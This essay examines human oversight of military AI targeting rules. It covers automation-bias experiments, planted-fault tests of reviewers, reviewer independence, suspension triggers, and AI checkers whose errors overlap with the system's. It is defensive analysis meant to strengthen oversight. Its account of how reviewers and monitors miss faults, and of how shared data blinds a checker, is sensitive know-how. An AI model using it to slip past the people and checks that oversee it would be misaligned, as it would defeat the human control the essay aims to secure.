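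Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the mammograms throughout, so being able to look again is not enough when the evidence is ambiguous. An overhead image of a lorry is probably closer in ambiguity to a mammogram than to the sight of a man with a rifle.

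### Does a reviewer make a faulty system look safe?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume they can, having a reviewer makes a system look acceptable even when the reviewer misses its errors, and it lets vendors and agencies avoid blame for the resulting harm.

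Villar makes a similar argument about war in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Villar objected that requiring a person's approval does not make AI targeting safe, because an officer who receives a finished target from software lacks the context to judge it. In Villar's view, the approval gives only an "illusory" legitimacy. Villar does not object to software that displays information and leaves people to work out what is a target.

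Shereshevsky complains that scholars have repeated the claim about rubber-stamping so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom" without evidence from targeting. The military experiments suggest that trained officers resist bad advice fairly well. If they do, the first flaw Green identifies is smaller in armed forces than in a welfare office. But the experiments gave people one decision at a time in calm conditions, and none reproduced a shift spent reviewing dozens of targets while a superior asks for more.

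An imperfect check can be worse than none if it leads the force to use the system more. Reviewers who catch half of the errors halve the number of wrong strikes if the total number of strikes stays the same. But if their presence reassures a government enough to approve three times as many strikes, wrong strikes rise by half. This effect is the most important part of Green's argument, but nobody has measured it for targeting software.

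Green criticizes case-level review, in which people judge an algorithm's individual outputs. His remedy is closer to rule-level review. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to approve. An army could not publish its thresholds, but it could show a legislature evidence that its reviewers find faults. A board that reviews targeting rules should have to meet the same standard, because its approval can also make a bad system seem legitimate.

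### From one answer to the whole rule

None of these experiments asked participants to review a rule. Participants could accept or reject the robot's next opinion, but could not look back over a hundred opinions, notice that they were random and switch the robot off. People reviewing a rule can do this, at least if somebody has recorded the right answers. They also have hours or days instead of seconds. But they don't see a particular person who might die, and they may have helped write the rule they are reviewing.

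The most closely related military experiment, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), is about values. 62 US cadets worked for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the rest. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot was about as persuasive as the person.

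It is alarming that people's answers about how many civilian deaths to accept for each soldier saved depended so much on who had spoken last, because that decision is close to setting a limit in a targeting rule. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the change may have come from people reconsidering on their own. A force could easily run a similar test by giving two panels the same proposed limit with the arguments in opposite orders, and treating the question as unsettled if their decisions differ.

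Software engineers have much more experience reviewing rules before anyone runs them. In the 1990s Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, search written specifications for faults. Some students looked for anything wrong, some used a general checklist, and others each had a procedure for finding one kind of fault. Students using the specialised procedures found roughly 35 per cent more faults than the others. Those using the checklist did no better than those with no method, and holding a meeting afterwards produced no net gain.

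This should transfer fairly well to written targeting rules, which are also specifications. One reviewer could look only for missing exceptions, such as the surrendered radar, and another only for what happens when data are missing. It transfers badly to learned rules, which have no text to read. Another limit is that the students had no commander waiting for their answer.

Audits of government algorithms are closer to the institutional setting in which targeting systems are reviewed. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six fell short of basic requirements. Outsiders with a right to inspect the systems can evidently find faults that the owners have tolerated. But this kind of audit mostly checks whether proper controls exist, not whether they would catch a bad rule in use.

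### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A force can measure its reviewers directly by giving them rules with known faults, as Porter and his colleagues did. The faulty rules must never reach a working system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that any such test has to count correct output left alone as well as errors caught, because otherwise reviewers would score best by objecting to everything.

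Let *h* be the share of faulty rules that a reviewer stops, and *f* the share of sound rules that the reviewer stops by mistake. Suppose each reviewer gets 40 rules, half of them faulty:

| Reviewer | Faulty rules stopped | Sound rules stopped | *h* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.60 |
| B | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.10 |

B catches more faults but can barely tell a bad rule from a good one. Tossing a coin would score about 0. One test of this size is not very precise, since catching 15 faults out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent, so the force should pool the results of several tests.

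Ordinary review records also help show whether reviewers are catching bad rules. If 10 per cent of the rules that come up for review are faulty and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, about six reviews in every 100 should end in a corrected or withdrawn rule. The chance of no corrections in 100 reviews would be about 0.2 per cent (0.94¹⁰⁰). A board that has approved 100 rules in a row therefore either has unusually good rules or is missing the bad ones, and testing it with planted faults can show which. Frequent changes don't prove that the reviews are good, however. Officers in Gaza described thresholds that moved often because commanders wanted more targets, so the record has to include the reason for each change.

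### Understanding and time

Reviewers who do not understand a rule do not know what to expect from it, so they cannot notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The experiments suggest that knowledge helps, but Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most willing to follow it. Short courses could therefore lead reviewers to defer to it too readily.

Telling people that an AI can be wrong only partly prevents them from repeating its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study, participants sorted pictures of cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type. Unwarned participants got that type wrong 35 per cent of the time and warned participants 32 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for people without the AI. The warning helped more in the second phase, when unwarned participants made the error in 24 per cent of cases and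 warned participants in 15 per cent.

Reviewers can test whether they understand a rule by predicting what it will do in 20 unfamiliar cases before they see the results. If their predictions are not much better than those of someone who has never read the rule, they are approving a rule they do not understand. If the system learned the rule from data, it may be that nobody understands it, including its developers. In that case, reviewers should insist on narrower limits and more checks of individual targets.

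People who are short of time are more likely to accept the answer already on the screen. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure was only part of the reason. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people watching for undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, but performance with the cues held up when they were tired.

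People who review rules do not have to work as fast as the reported 20 seconds per Lavender target, but a headquarters can easily rush them. A log of the hours they spent does not show whether they had enough time. To test this, the force can plant similar sets of faults for two groups of reviewers and give one group an hour and the other three hours. If the group with three hours finds many more faults, one hour is too short.

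### Independent information and feedback

In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the robot agreed at random and its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Reviewers of a real rule make the same mistake if they check a target list against a report drawn from the same database. The operators in the Patriot case who agreed that the target was a missile had a similar problem.

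*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study of face matching, cites preliminary findings that having people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance. This cannot be sufficient, because Holbrook's participants also decided first and most still deferred to the machine. Reviewers also need evidence they can go back and check. For the 200-metre clause, that could be a recent photograph or a public map of clinics that the targeting system does not use.

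Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which crews whose electronic checklists gave wrong cues followed those cues more often than crews with paper checklists did. The crews with electronic checklists also talked less with each other before acting. Two reviewers should therefore each write down their findings before discussing them.

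Staff can test whether reviewers have independent information by corrupting the system's data in an exercise, for example by moving a hospital 400 metres on the no-strike list. Reviewers who have another source should notice that the hospital's location is wrong, while those who only check that the rule matches the list will approve the rule.

Good information before a decision is not much use if reviewers never learn what happened afterwards. Holbrook's participants saw 12 random opinions and never learned which were wrong, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Feedback can also mislead reviewers when a tool has been accurate so far. The radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, and a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers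 may therefore pay the least attention to a rule that has worked for six months, just as the enemy learns to exploit it.

The force has reason to send reviewers a deliberately unrepresentative file of every known error and near miss, alongside a random sample for estimating the overall error rate. It can also measure how many days pass between the discovery of an error in the field and the time someone who can change the rule learns of it. In Minab, the error had apparently been discovered several years before the missile hit but had still not reached such a person.

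### Independence and the power to stop

A reviewer whose promotion depends on the programme's success has a reason to play down its faults. The experiments offer little evidence on this because their participants had nothing at stake. Tossell's study of cadets does show how far a trusted adviser can sway a judgement, and in many headquarters the adviser who knows the system best works for the people who built it. The Dutch auditors, by contrast, worked for a body outside the agencies they examined.

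Reviewers who are fully separate from the programme know less about the war and take longer to understand the rule. A mixed arrangement seems better, with insiders who explain the system and outsiders who sign the finding. The force can occasionally give the same rule to an inside team and an outside team without telling either about the other. If the inside team regularly passes faults that the outside team stops, it is too close to the programme. The force can also check who writes the reviewers' annual appraisals.

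The last condition is that reviewers have the authority to get a bad rule corrected. As noted in an article in FedScoop, a news site about government technology, a person can satisfy a requirement for human review and still lack the information, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Commanders in the Iran campaign could reportedly proceed despite warnings that records were old. If a reviewer's objection is only a warning, commanders could proceed despite that too.

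Reviewers who have the power to correct a bad rule may not use it. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after its flight-control software, relying on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US aviation regulator projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after a second crash the following March. The regulator would have seen the airlines' losses from a grounding immediately, whereas another crash was only a risk.

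Reviewers can make suspension easier by agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as two confirmed strikes on civilian radars in a month. Once the trigger is met, the rule lapses automatically, and a commander who wants it back has to sign to reinstate it. Staff can test this during an exercise by having a reviewer suspend a rule without notice and timing how long the last unit takes to stop using it. If a battery is still using the rule the next morning, the reviewer has little practical power to suspend it.

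### What review costs

Reviewing a rule takes relatively little labour. Five people working on one rule for a full week spend 200 hours, while checking every target in the earlier example takes 333 hours a day. But few people understand both the law and the software, so a force that needs them for ten rules at once will have to decide which rules can wait. Rules that permit attacks, cover the most targets or rely on the oldest data should probably come first.

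A bigger objection to suspending a rule is the delay. Suppose a rule was recommending 100 targets a day, 95 of them right, and reviewers suspend it for a two-day review. The suspension holds up 190 good recommendations to prevent 10 bad ones. If the 190 are bunkers, the force can strike them on the third day and loses fairly little. If they are mobile launchers, many will have moved by then, and some may have fired at a town. Reviewers can reduce this harm by suspending the rule only for the class of object in which the fault appeared, or by having people check those cases individually during the review.

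Forgoing some lawful strikes is not really a loss. Shereshevsky argues that a shortage of targets once restrained attacks, and that software removes this restraint by producing 50 lawful targets a day where people once found 100 a year. He and Yuval Shany consider several remedies, including presuming that a software-assisted strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, and allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that both would be hard to define and could encourage an enemy to hide among civilians. But a commander who counts every lawful target not attacked as a loss assumes that more strikes are better, and reviewers should examine that assumption too.

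The risk of leaks is the hardest drawback of review to reduce. Each extra reviewer could reveal the threshold, and an enemy who learns that a force has suspended its rule on radars may switch on all its radars. Reviewers with security clearance from another service, or an inspector who reports privately to a legislative committee, can provide some independence at modest risk, but not the public approval that Green wants. A government could still publish the number of reviews, how many led to a change and how reviewers scored on planted faults, since these figures would not help an enemy decide where to place its radars.

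### Using AI to check AI

Much of the reviewers' work is reading, comparing and searching, which software can do quickly. An AI assistant could compare every entry on a target list with public maps of schools, look for unanswered notes from analysts, or generate a thousand boundary cases for the 200-metre clause. A team of five reviewers could then spend its week on the 30 most suspicious results.

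The assistant may be wrong about the same things as the system. In a 1986 paper, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers working independently make different mistakes. They had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million cases. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. They failed on the same cases far more often than would be expected by chance. Apparently some parts of the problem were hard, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Two AI models trained on similar data could be expected to share at least as many errors.

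An AI checker can miss many more faults than usual if it relies on the same flawed data as the rules it checks. Suppose a set of rules contains 20 faults and the checker normally finds 90 per cent of them, leaving two. If ten of the faults come from an outdated database that the checker also uses, it will miss those ten and, at its usual rate, one of the others. Eleven faults will then go unreported, although reviewers relying on the checker's usual success rate would expect only two.

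Buying the checker from another company helps only if it also uses different data. A force should test the checker on faults from real incidents, because an AI that generates the test cases will tend to leave out faults it cannot come up with. The force should also measure how far the two systems' errors overlap. If the targeting system gets 5 per cent of test cases wrong and the checker misses 10 per cent of errors on average, 0.5 per cent of cases would be wrong and undetected if their mistakes were independent. A result of 2 per cent would mean that the two share many errors.

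People may also defer to the checker, which would bring back the problem it was meant to solve. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that the fluent prose of generative models makes automation bias worse, though the studies it covers have not tested this. Reviewers should record their own findings before they open the checker's report. They should also examine a random sample of the rules it has passed, since nobody else will check those.
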